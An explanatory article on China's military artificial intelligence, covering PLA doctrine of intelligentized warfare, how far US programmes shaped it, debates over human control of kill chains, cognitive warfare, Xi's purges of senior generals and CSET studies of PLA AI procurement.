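# Military artificial intelligence in China and Chinese warnings of an AI arms race

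## How China and Russia took up military AI after the United States

Military artificial intelligence is software that does work for armed forces that once required human perception or judgement, such as spotting a truck in drone footage, steering an uncrewed boat or drafting a plan of attack. The United States, China and Russia are all building it into their forces. Public debate has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Much of the software is less dramatic, such as decision-support systems, which sort information or propose options but leave the order to a commander.

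China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), treat AI as the next stage of warfare, yet Chinese officers, scholars and officials also warn that competition over military AI could become an arms race, weaken nuclear deterrence and make crises harder to control. The common claim that China and Russia took up the technology because the United States did so first is partly right for China and hard to establish for Russia.

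### The party's army and its vocabulary

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, which commands it through the Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping. The state formally has its own commission, but the two normally have the same members. The commission used to have seven members. In August 2026 China removed two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, from the state commission, which left only Xi and one other active member, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party expelled both men the next month, according to *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military for serious discipline, law violations* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency. The one remaining general is Zhang Shengmin, the vice chairman. Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo and seeks to strengthen party discipline*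 (2026) covers his promotion to the party's Politburo. Liu had been chief of the Joint Staff Department, which in 2016 called for AI in the command of joint operations.

Chinese military writers divide modernization into three phases. Mechanized warfare depends on engines and armour, as in tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatized warfare adds sensors, networks and precision guidance. In intelligentized warfare, AI shapes weapons, intelligence and command. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that these phases overlap. In a speech in October 2017, when the PLA had not yet finished mechanizing, Xi told it to achieve basic mechanization by 2020, make progress toward informatization by then, and speed up intelligentization.

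The second phase, informatization, gave the PLA a practical reason to pursue the third. Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, drew on Chinese military journals, newspapers, plans and patents for *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), one of the first detailed studies of the subject. According to the study, informatization gave the PLA more sensor data and raw intelligence than its staffs could process, which created a bottleneck for commanders. Chinese officers hoped that AI would clear it.

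### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a build-up in which each side arms in response to the other. Two countries that both buy more weapons for reasons of their own are not in an arms race.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and arm in response, even if neither has aggressive plans. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

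Software makes the second condition likely, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show how well a target-recognition program works. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania argued that AI often improves existing weapons in ways outsiders cannot readily observe, so each military may overestimate the other and invest more. Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that it is still impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA has built AI into its present forces. Kania nevertheless called the phrase "arms race" inadequate and incomplete, because AI is a family of technologies with many uses, not a single weapon that two sides can stockpile.

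Strategic stability means that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. AI could weaken or strengthen this stability. If software helped one side find the other's hidden missiles, the side with the exposed missiles would have a reason to fire early or to build more. But Kania pointed out that better early warning might calm a crisis by making China more confident that it could respond to an attack.

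### From the Third Offset to Putin's remark

Accounts usually begin with 15 November 2014, when US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a "defense innovation initiative" in a speech at the Reagan Library in California. It included a programme to seek breakthroughs in robotics, big data, autonomous systems and 3D printing. Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014) lists the rise of China and Russia and the need for private industry's expertise among his reasons. The initiative was soon also called the Third Offset Strategy. *Press Note* (FitzGerald and Brimley, 2014) traces its preparation to Robert Work's confirmation as deputy secretary of defense.

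An "offset" here is a technical lead that makes up for an opponent's strengths. The first was nuclear weapons, and the second combined stealth, precision strike and networks linking sensors to weapons. Work envisioned the third as learning machines, closer collaboration between people and machines, and networked autonomous weapons. It was more a direction of research than a finished plan. In a speech that Small Wars Journal published, a Pentagon leader acknowledged that "offset strategies", in the plural, might be more accurate.

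AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go impressed the PLA more than any other event. The program, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in the spring of 2016 and China's Ke Jie, then the world champion, at Wuzhen in China in May 2017. It used one set of neural networks to judge positions and another to choose moves. DeepMind had trained them first on games by human experts and then on games the program played against itself. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania 2017) reports that Chinese censors forbade websites to stream the Wuzhen match live.

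Within weeks of the first match, PLA officers and academics held seminars and workshops on it. They thought AlphaGo showed that a machine could do the kind of planning commanders do and find moves no person would have tried. In August 2016 the Joint Staff Department cited the victory as proof of AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command and planning. By September 2017 a Chinese institute was staging its own contest between people and a machine, a war game in which an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat the human teams seven to one.

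Go is an imperfect analogy for war because both players see the whole board and the rules never change, whereas a commander sees only part of the battlefield and faces an enemy who may be deceiving them. Chinese specialists knew this. According to Kania, PLA researchers wrote that suitable training data was scarce, especially data about an opponent, and that the "art of command" had not yet been automated.

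Meanwhile the Pentagon had begun to turn the Third Offset into working software. On 26 April 2017 Work signed the memorandum that created Project Maven, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), citing the need to "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The project's first task was much narrower. Analysts had millions of hours of video to get through, and the department wanted algorithms that could recognize 38 classes of objects, chiefly for the fight against the Islamic State. The team started with six people, and its software was soon in use in that war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

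China's government, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's "premier global AI innovation center" by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion at the time. Most of it concerned research, industry and training specialists, but it also set out defence uses for AI in command decision support, war-gaming and simulation, and equipment. It invoked military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work.

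In early September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in artificial intelligence would "become the ruler of the world". Many later retellings omit his mention of AI's "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict", which *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) includes. At the party congress in October, Xi made intelligentization an aim of the PLA.

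### How far the United States was the model

The dates fit the idea that China followed the United States, but prove little on their own. Hagel spoke in 2014, AlphaGo won in 2016, and China's plan and Xi's instruction came in 2017. The dates also suggest that Project Maven did not prompt the plan. Maven began only three months before the plan came out, which is very little time to draft a national strategy, and China's premier had already put AI in the government's annual work report in March 2017, before Maven existed.

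PLA writings are better evidence. Kania found that PLA authors followed the Third Offset closely. They feared a "generational gap" between the Chinese and US militaries, and even a "technological surprise attack" if China failed to keep up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology body, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

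PLA theorists borrowed many specific ideas from the United States. These are stronger evidence of American influence than the broad similarity between the two countries' programmes, since any army that looked at the same technology would probably think of drones and image analysis. The theorists adopted the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves each action, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. The distinction also appeared in a Chinese patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones. PLA theorists wrote about the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised. In several articles, they also analysed in detail Deep Green, a project that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran in the mid-2000s. Deep Green was meant to generate possible courses of action for a commander, weigh them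 and estimate the effect of each decision. Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, who led work on computerized war games, studied it closely.

According to Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, Chinese military authors still supported their case for urgency with the Pentagon's AI strategy, its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the findings of a US national commission on AI. All the authors Dahm cites believed China was well behind the United States. They also quoted Putin's remark, in an article whose title referred to the quiet rise of an AI arms race, and pointed to Russian progress in unmanned systems as a further sign that the PLA was lagging.

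The Chinese effort, however, began well before Hagel's 2014 speech on the Third Offset, so the early work cannot have been copied from it. The 863 Program, a state research fund, paid for work on intelligent robotics and computing from the mid-1980s. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University, published a book on intelligentized warfare in the early 2000s. Around the same time, a state missile maker took up the idea of making missiles "intelligent". In 2006, a team under Liu Zhong at the National University of Defense Technology began work on automating parts of the PLA's command systems.

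China also had its own industrial reasons for pursuing AI. Its leaders made AI a national priority in 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, according to *China's Military Employment of Artificial Intelligence and Its Security Implications*. That May, the government issued Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covered robotics, intelligent manufacturing and self-driving vehicles. The head of the search company Baidu was already lobbying for a national "China Brain" programme. Given these ambitions, China would have developed a large AI industry that its army could use, whatever the Pentagon did.

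PLA officers studied the Gulf War of 1991, in which American sensors, networks and guided weapons helped defeat a large Iraqi army in about six weeks, and concluded that their own forces were out of date. By 2002 a Chinese defence white paper described war as moving toward informatization, and the PLA spent the following years arguing over what that meant. The doctrine that came out of this argument stressed paralysing an enemy's information systems. Dahm reads intelligentized warfare as an extension of that doctrine rather than an American import.

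This older history weakens the claim that China started because of the Third Offset. It does much less to show that China acted independently of the United States, because the PLA learned from the US-led Gulf War how far it lagged behind American forces. From the 1990s, Chinese planners sought "trump card" weapons to attack the weak points of US battle networks. US officials then launched the Third Offset in part because Chinese and Russian forces had become better at keeping American forces at a distance. Each side can therefore describe its actions as a response to the other's, as is typical in a security dilemma.

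On balance, the United States gave the PLA a standard to measure itself against, much of its vocabulary and a strong sense of urgency. The research base, the industrial policy and the doctrine that AI had to fit were Chinese. Kania later wrote for the Hoover Institution that US initiatives "intensified" a Chinese effort and that AlphaGo catalysed state support "to some extent", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

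There is much less evidence that Russia followed the United States than that China did. Hagel named Russia as a reason for the Third Offset, and Putin spoke three years later, but that sequence does not show that Russia was following the United States. Russia had its own tradition of such work. The Red Army used radio-controlled tanks in the Winter War against Finland. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on a nuclear launch order if an attack had cut off the leadership. Soviet theorists also developed the idea of the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which joins sensors to long-range weapons so that forces can hit a target soon after finding it. Kania notes that they saw how information technology would change war before the Americans did, although the Americans had better technology. Russia also copied the United States, modeling the research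 foundation it set up in 2012 on DARPA. Most likely, Russia revived old interests while also watching the United States.

Professor Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology has written of the acute risks that AI brings to war through its speed and its potential for error. The same university, which belongs to the PLA, has developed and flown swarms of drones. China may be sincere in both warning about military AI and building it, since a general can believe that a race is dangerous and that losing it would be worse. Or the warnings may be an easy way to slow a rival that is ahead. A sincere government should be willing to accept limits on its own forces if others accept them too, while one trying to slow a rival would prefer limits that fall mainly on others.

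## What Chinese leaders and military writers say AI is for

The authority of a Chinese statement about military AI depends on who makes it. Xi's instructions bind the whole PLA. Five-year plans direct money and industry, defence white papers explain policy to foreign governments and the Chinese public, and military textbooks teach officers how to think about war. Officers and academics discuss how to carry out the policy in the PLA's newspaper and journals. Their articles have less authority than any of these sources, but go into far more detail than Xi does about what AI systems would do.

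### Xi's instruction and the official texts

On 30 July 2026 Xi led a study session of the Politburo, the party's group of senior leaders. He called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for further work on the "network information system", the PLA's term for the links between its sensors, headquarters and weapons. The purpose was "to gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

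Xi gave no date for completing the system, but he tied the work to the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027 and asked for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". He also demanded more action against corruption. "The barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command," he told the session, according to Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026). Xi was concerned here with the party's control over its soldiers. Xinhua's summary contains nothing about who should approve a machine's choices or about the danger of an arms race.

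The instruction continued an existing policy. Xi's 2022 report to the party congress had already paired unmanned, intelligent forces with the network information system. In 2020 he had summed up the PLA's modernization as "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", leading to a world-class military by the middle of the century, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from RAND, an American research organization.

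The party's Central Committee produced its recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026–2030) at an October 2025 meeting, which Brookings' *Assessing China's Fourth Plenum* describes. Like the previous plan, the recommendations call for faster progress on all three phases together. The PLA therefore does not have to finish networking its forces before it starts adding AI to them.

The defence white paper of July 2019 was more tentative, describing war as moving toward its informatized form, with intelligent warfare "on the horizon". It also acknowledged that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries and named technological surprise as a risk to China. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, describes informatized war as developing toward intelligentization. The textbook is a good guide to what senior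 officers learn, but it was written by academics and does not have the force of an order.

By the autumn of 2026, Chinese military writers thought the first signs of intelligentized warfare had appeared. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), a 2026 article in PLA Daily, added that better technology does not turn into fighting power by itself. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only once armies had changed their organization, tactics and command to suit them.

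### From sensor to strike

Most of the detailed writing concerns the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and checking the damage. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. Many writers wanted AI mainly to make this chain faster and let it handle more targets at once. PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, published one or two articles a month on the idea.

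The chain starts with data from satellites, radars, drones and ships, which software searches for targets. Much of the research is on small parts of this job, such as sharpening murky underwater images or recognizing when an enemy is jamming a radar. Four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University worked on predicting the purpose of an approaching drone. A defender who can tell decoys from attack drones can avoid wasting missiles on decoys.

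Software then has to combine the data into one picture. At present, separate intelligence systems cover land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum and computer networks, so a commander may never see the whole situation. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, addressed this problem in a 2026 article in *China Military Science*, the country's leading defence journal. Zhu wants the PLA to collect enormous amounts of combat data and analyse it quickly enough to show the battlefield live, according to a Ukrainian report on the article, *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026).

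Algorithms use this picture to draw up and compare plans. Zhu would have them find the best plan and would use AI to automate decisions in real time. Scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology were more cautious in the same journal. According to Syzov's summary of their article, they wanted people and machines to decide together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop their own plans.

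The next step is to choose the weapons. Gao and Chen, from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, described this step in a 2025 account that Wang and colleagues translate. Commanders would issue a list of targets that changes from minute to minute, instead of fixing in advance which unit will attack which target. Software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each would do and assign the tasks. Gao and Chen call the software a decision-support system, but it would assign the strikes itself, "autonomously closing the kill chain".

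Three military writers, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, expect forces to feed the results of each engagement back into the system and keep updating their algorithms during a war. PLA Daily published their article on how combat systems become intelligent, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, on 12 November 2026, and it also appears on China Military Online. They think the side that learns faster gains a growing advantage the longer the war goes on, so superiority at the start will not last by itself.

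These statements describe how China intends to use AI. Chinese specialists themselves question whether the data and algorithms are good enough, and much of the research that Wang and colleagues list deals with unsolved problems such as slow or broken communications between drones.

The PLA also wants AI for logistics. In the period Wang and colleagues studied, Chinese media covered supply and maintenance in more depth than they usually covered weapons. Army, navy and air force units reported using AI to manage warehouses, and researchers proposed using it to forecast how much fuel aircraft will need and when equipment will fail. Three scholars at the Engineering University of the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force argued that supply limits how fast any large attack can move. These uses are the least controversial, but they matter for the military balance because an army that can move ammunition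 faster can also mobilize for war faster.

Some of these writers want more than parity with the United States. In 2017, PLA authors feared a "generational gap" between themselves and the Americans. In 2025, Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, wrote of creating a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries, presumably in China's favour.

### Where a person decides

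PLA writers agree that a person must keep the final say, but they differ on what that means in practice. According to its summary, PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), a December article on how commanders should meet the challenge of algorithms, says that people contribute an understanding of complex situations, value judgments and ultimate responsibility, while machines are good at calculating quickly, recognizing patterns and handling large amounts of information. It describes the human role in decisions about war as irreplaceable.

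Sheng, Liang and Song also call the human the "final arbiter", but they expect the human to intervene less and less often. They describe a person moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and perhaps eventually "out of the loop", with the system adapting by itself. They see this happening in three stages, in which armed forces first add AI to their existing structure, then rebuild the structure around it, and finally run systems that sense, decide and learn largely on their own.

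The three authors reconcile this with human authority by moving the decision earlier. Central headquarters would set rules of engagement, limits of authority and rules for cooperation instead of controlling each unit. Large numbers of "micro decision centres" would then observe, judge and act within those rules. For example, a commander might decide in the morning that drones may attack any warship of a certain class inside a certain area. If a drone sinks one that afternoon without asking anyone, a human has approved attacks on that category of ship, but nobody has considered that particular ship or whether something has changed since the morning.

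A promise of human authority therefore does not rule out autonomous weapons, since a weapon can be autonomous even if a person wrote its rules and switched it on. An earlier series by PLA researchers in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the party's training school, was more open about how people and AI would divide decisions. Liu reported in *Chinese military researchers zero in on AI-driven navy, space combat* that the researchers said AI could help people decide faster and, in some cases, make complex tactical decisions independently.

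Giving more decisions to lower levels is also hard to reconcile with the party's control of the army from the top. As one answer, PLA Daily's *善于向"柔性指挥"要战斗力* (2026), an October article in favour of "flexible command", recommends "dynamic authorization". Commanders would widen or narrow a unit's freedom to act as conditions change, but command would have to stay centralized and unified.

Sheng, Liang and Song propose that developers test a system's stability before the PLA uses it and build points for human review into the chain of decisions. They also propose that the software pass a question to a person when it has low confidence in its answer. That last measure would catch only low-confidence mistakes. A badly trained system can be wrong and highly confident, and then nothing would alert the person supervising it. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), a November article on uncertainty in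 intelligentized command, comes close to this objection. It argues that AI has made the battlefield more transparent but has not removed uncertainty from command. Instead, the article says, AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain, in a form that is harder to notice.

Sheng, Liang and Song also list an arms race among the risks, and they want international rules to set red lines for military AI. Thirteen days later, PLA Daily published a short commentary with the opposite emphasis, Zhang Xicheng's (2026) *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*. It compared intelligentization to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first. Zhang argued that a military that is half a beat slow will struggle to catch up, so the PLA has no choice but to compete for the lead. Zhang also complained that some units have received new equipment but still plan operations from old experience and habit, and that advanced machines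 become "technological ornaments" when their data do not connect.

These authors may not disagree, though newspapers do print conflicting views. Sheng and the others also name competition between the major powers as one cause of the change, and describe getting ahead as a way to keep an advantage. Such warnings seem to be uncommon in specialist writing. Wang and colleagues found little attention in their sample to escalation, political instability or AI systems acting outside human control, all of which Western authors discuss regularly.

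### Cognitive warfare

Zhu's article gives a central place to cognitive warfare, the effort to shape what an opponent perceives, believes and decides. In Syzov's summary, Zhu expects it to be the core of advanced combat power, in contrast to traditional fighting in the physical world. Zhu argues that the PLA should use AI to get ahead of its opponent in understanding the situation, making command decisions and waging psychological warfare.

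Together, these three make the term very broad. It covers propaganda and false information directed at a population, but also ordinary military speed. If Chinese commanders understand a situation and act before their opponents do, the opponents have to respond to events they no longer understand. In a March 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, the interviewee made a similar point about Chinese cognitive operations in general, saying that the main question is whether the PLA has built AI into its doctrine and planning to "compress or seize decision-making", though foreigners often imagine an attempt at "mind control".

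He Fuchu, another senior officer and a vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, used more dramatic language when he predicted that "the human brain will become a new combat space". Cheatham, Geyer and colleagues (2025) quote him at the start of an article on cognitive warfare. His prediction and Zhu's article are evidence that influential officers see an opponent's judgement as one of the things AI should help them attack, though neither describes a weapon.

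That ambition bears on the PLA's warnings about crises, because a force that aims to confuse the other side's leaders makes it harder for officials on both sides to understand what is happening and avoid a war by mistake. Zhu presents the new capabilities as a form of deterrence. Zhu writes that China can gain "relatively large strategic advantages" from fairly small investments by concentrating on areas such as hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems.

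Zhu is one general writing in one journal, and the article argues for what the PLA should do. Zhu's post gives it more weight than a newspaper commentary. The call to automate decisions in real time is vague enough to cover scheduling reconnaissance flights or choosing which ship to sink, and only the second conflicts with what PLA Daily regularly prints about human authority.

### How often PLA Daily insists on the commander

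Individual articles cannot show whether an idea is common, so Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, tried to find out by counting. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

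Lim sorted the articles by searching their full text for Chinese keywords and for combinations of phrases near each other, rather than having a person or a trained classifier sort them one by one. An article counted as asserting the commander's authority if it explicitly left the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a person. Typical wording included "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop".

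| Articles in PLA Daily | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Asserting the human commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

PLA Daily therefore kept repeating the reassurance as it became more enthusiastic about AI. Assertions of the commander's authority increased mostly because the number of articles connecting AI with command roughly tripled over the same years. As a share of articles that mention AI, these assertions rose only from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent.

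Lim also found that the articles defended human command in military terms, such as the battlefield and the commander's responsibility, more than 20 times as often as they invoked the party. One 2025 article argued that only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, because professional duty and party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's role may also be protecting the officer corps from political interference.

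PLA Daily is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, so everything in it has official approval. The counts therefore show which position the institution has kept endorsing. As Lim acknowledges, they cannot show what officers privately believe. They also cannot show how the PLA has set up its software or what a unit would do with it in combat.

Keyword counts can also misclassify articles like the one by Sheng, Liang and Song. It appeared after the period Lim studied, but it contains both "in the loop" and "final arbiter", so Lim's method would probably count it as an assertion of human authority. Yet Sheng, Liang and Song expect the person to end up outside the loop. If many of the 153 articles from 2025 are similar, which only reading them would show, the newspaper's commitment to human authority is weaker than the total suggests.

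### The purges

Lim's larger argument concerns Xi's removal of the officers whom PLA Daily calls irreplaceable. Li Shangfu fell in October 2023, Miao Hua in November 2024 and He Weidong in October 2025, according to Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026), and investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli followed on 24 January 2026. All five had sat on the Central Military Commission. Lim describes Zhang Youxia and Liu as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin, the general who remains, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

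Posts below the commission were also vacant when Lim wrote in August 2026. The Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, had no chief for the first time since the Cultural Revolution. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent occupants.

Lim believes the purges and the interest in AI both arise because Xi does not fully trust the PLA's commanders. The analysts Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul had already suggested in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders may want decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Lim found almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily, whose contributors assign machines a supporting role. If Xi is using AI to replace experienced judgement, he is going against the army's stated position.

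Such a policy could also make the software less reliable. An officer who has seen superiors disappear has good reason to report that training went well and equipment is ready. Decision-support systems that draw on these reports would work from false information, but their output would look objective. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) had raised a related worry, that subordinates filter intelligence to suit their leaders. Lim limits the argument to systems that depend on human reports. A program that finds ships in satellite images does not use a brigade's account of its readiness, so the purges would affect it much less.

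The leadership knows that false reporting occurs. Lim notes that in late 2025 the commission used new disciplinary rules to caution units against faking their readiness for war or inventing training results. PLA Daily also discusses bad data. About 340 articles in Lim's collection linked AI to data quality or management, and the yearly number rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. The term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. But Lim found no article that connected the pressure on officers to misreport with the data that military AI would use.

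Lim does not claim to know which of two explanations for that silence is right. PLA experts may not have seen the connection, or they may see it clearly but be unable to publish it because they would be blaming Xi's own campaign. The second explanation seems more likely because the newspaper prints so much about each half of the problem. Even then the problem could be serious, because officers cannot openly debate or train against something they cannot mention. They could still deal with it in classified work, which a newspaper search would not detect.

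Lim's claim that Xi is betting on AI to replace his generals is weaker than the claim about bad data. China officially attributes the latest expulsions to corruption involving "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). Official explanations deserve some suspicion, but a study of officers' careers in China Leadership Monitor also found more support for the view that most purges aim to clean up corruption-prone parts of the PLA and prepare it for combat by 2027, though it concluded that the purges had probably set those preparations back. The PLA would also want decision-support systems even if Xi trusted all his generals. Its researchers began automating parts of the command system in 2006, and Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, years before the present commission existed.

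The purges could still change how the PLA uses AI systems. An inexperienced commander may find it harder to recognize a bad recommendation, and a frightened one may prefer to follow the software so that he can blame it if something goes wrong. CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* concludes that the removals will probably harm readiness for the next few years while making the force more politically reliable. Greater political reliability would do little to help officers recognize the software's mistakes.

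Lim pointed out that Xi could fill the commission quickly, at a single full meeting of the Central Committee. The committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026, according to the *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). On the last day, ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) still described Zhang Shengmin as the commission's only remaining general. This fits Lim's view that Xi can tolerate the vacancies, though Xi may be waiting for the normal end of the commission's term. NPR's *China's military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) reports that a new commission is expected to be announced in the autumn of 2027.

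## What purchases, research and displayed weapons show

Military newspapers may print a proposal for years without anyone funding it. Purchasing records show which ideas PLA offices have funded, and weapons displays show what Chinese industry has built. Neither shows whether a unit could use the equipment in a war.

These kinds of evidence differ in strength. A tender, or public request for bids, shows that an office wants something, but perhaps no supplier can make it. An award notice shows that the office has chosen a supplier, but the supplier may still fail to deliver. A research paper may describe an algorithm that has run only in simulation. A parade displays hardware, but spectators cannot check the software or even be sure that a vehicle is not a mock-up. In an exercise, soldiers handle the equipment, though usually in a planned scenario. The best evidence is a unit using a system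 in its ordinary duties, where other countries can observe it.

### Three studies of the purchasing records

CSET has published the most detailed work on the purchase records. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. They sorted the contracts by hand into seven uses and had AI software check the results, according to CSET's newsletter *IBM Watson leaves China in defeat*. CSET also compared Chinese and American purchases from April to November 2020 in seven categories: autonomous vehicles, intelligence and surveillance, maintenance and logistics, electronic warfare, simulation and training, command, and target recognition.

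Of the 273 suppliers in the 2021 study, most were private firms and only 8 percent were under US export controls or sanctions. The study also suggested that China might be spending at least as much on military AI as the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence*. The study's records predate ChatGPT and the October 2022 US ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, so it is now mostly useful as a baseline.

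*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses a much larger sample of 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers searched procurement documents for a long list of Chinese terms, such as "target recognition", "swarm" and "unmanned". They then classified each notice twice, once by the keywords in its title and once with an OpenAI language model that applied a written definition of AI. If the two results differed, a person read the document and decided.

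The definition was broad, covering any hardware that might carry AI, including drones and specialized chips, as well as ordinary data collection and labelling. The title keywords included "data", "server" and "simulation". Some of the 2,857 contracts therefore probably involve very little AI. But the sample contains no classified purchases, which must include many of the most important ones.

The sums are small compared with the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its armed forces each year. About three-quarters of the notices gave a price, and these contracts totaled $535.5 million over two years, or roughly $256,000 each. Some records from early 2023 are missing, so the fairest comparison is between the last eight months of each year. The number of awards rose 20 percent between those periods, from 1,039 to 1,249, though the study gives the increase as 16 percent. The value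 of the contracts rose 12.5 percent.

In the third study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used the same method to find more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from the same two years. They read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later work. They did not count requests by task because many tenders were vague or covered several tasks, so when they report that requests clustered in some area, they are making a judgement based on reading many tenders. The tenders have since gone offline and CSET withholds references to individual documents, so outsiders have to ask CSET to check a quotation.

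### Who wins the contracts

The contracts in the 2025 study went to 1,560 organizations. McFaul and his co-authors looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's. They call a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it does not report state ownership.

| Type of supplier | Number with two or more awards | Total disclosed value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
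| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts (764), but state companies took most of the money. The largest winner among the state companies was China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a maker of radars, command systems and drones, with 90 contracts. One of its institutes in Nanjing received $5.1 million to build a system for gathering and using large amounts of data. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research body, won 92 contracts worth $19.8 million. Its Institute of Automation, which built the war-gaming program CASIA-Prophet, won work on audio processing and on identifying magnetic anomalies, which may help detect hidden objects.

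Another 114 contracts went to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with long-standing ties to the military. Universities better known for civilian research also won contracts. Tsinghua University won one for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones. East China Normal University, which an Australian tracker of defence links rated "low risk", won one for software that analyses the surroundings of unmanned vehicles.

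The top nontraditional vendor was iFlytek Digital, with 20 contracts, including one for speech translation and one for a decision-support system. Despite that label, the company belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition firm with a large role in Chinese state surveillance, until 2021, when ownership passed to a group of iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of their nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

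The study found that each type of supplier won between 61 and 63 percent of its recorded bids, and the researchers took this as a sign that state companies face real competition. This inference is shaky because a notice names at most the three most competitive bidders. If a small firm usually finishes fifth, its failures do not appear, and its success rate looks much better than it is.

The clearest success for military-civil fusion is Sichuan Tengden, a drone company. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. Tengden sold its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases of the PLA buying a complete weapon system from a company that is not state-owned. But Tengden relied on a state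 designer's experience and public money, so it was not an outsider to the state sector.

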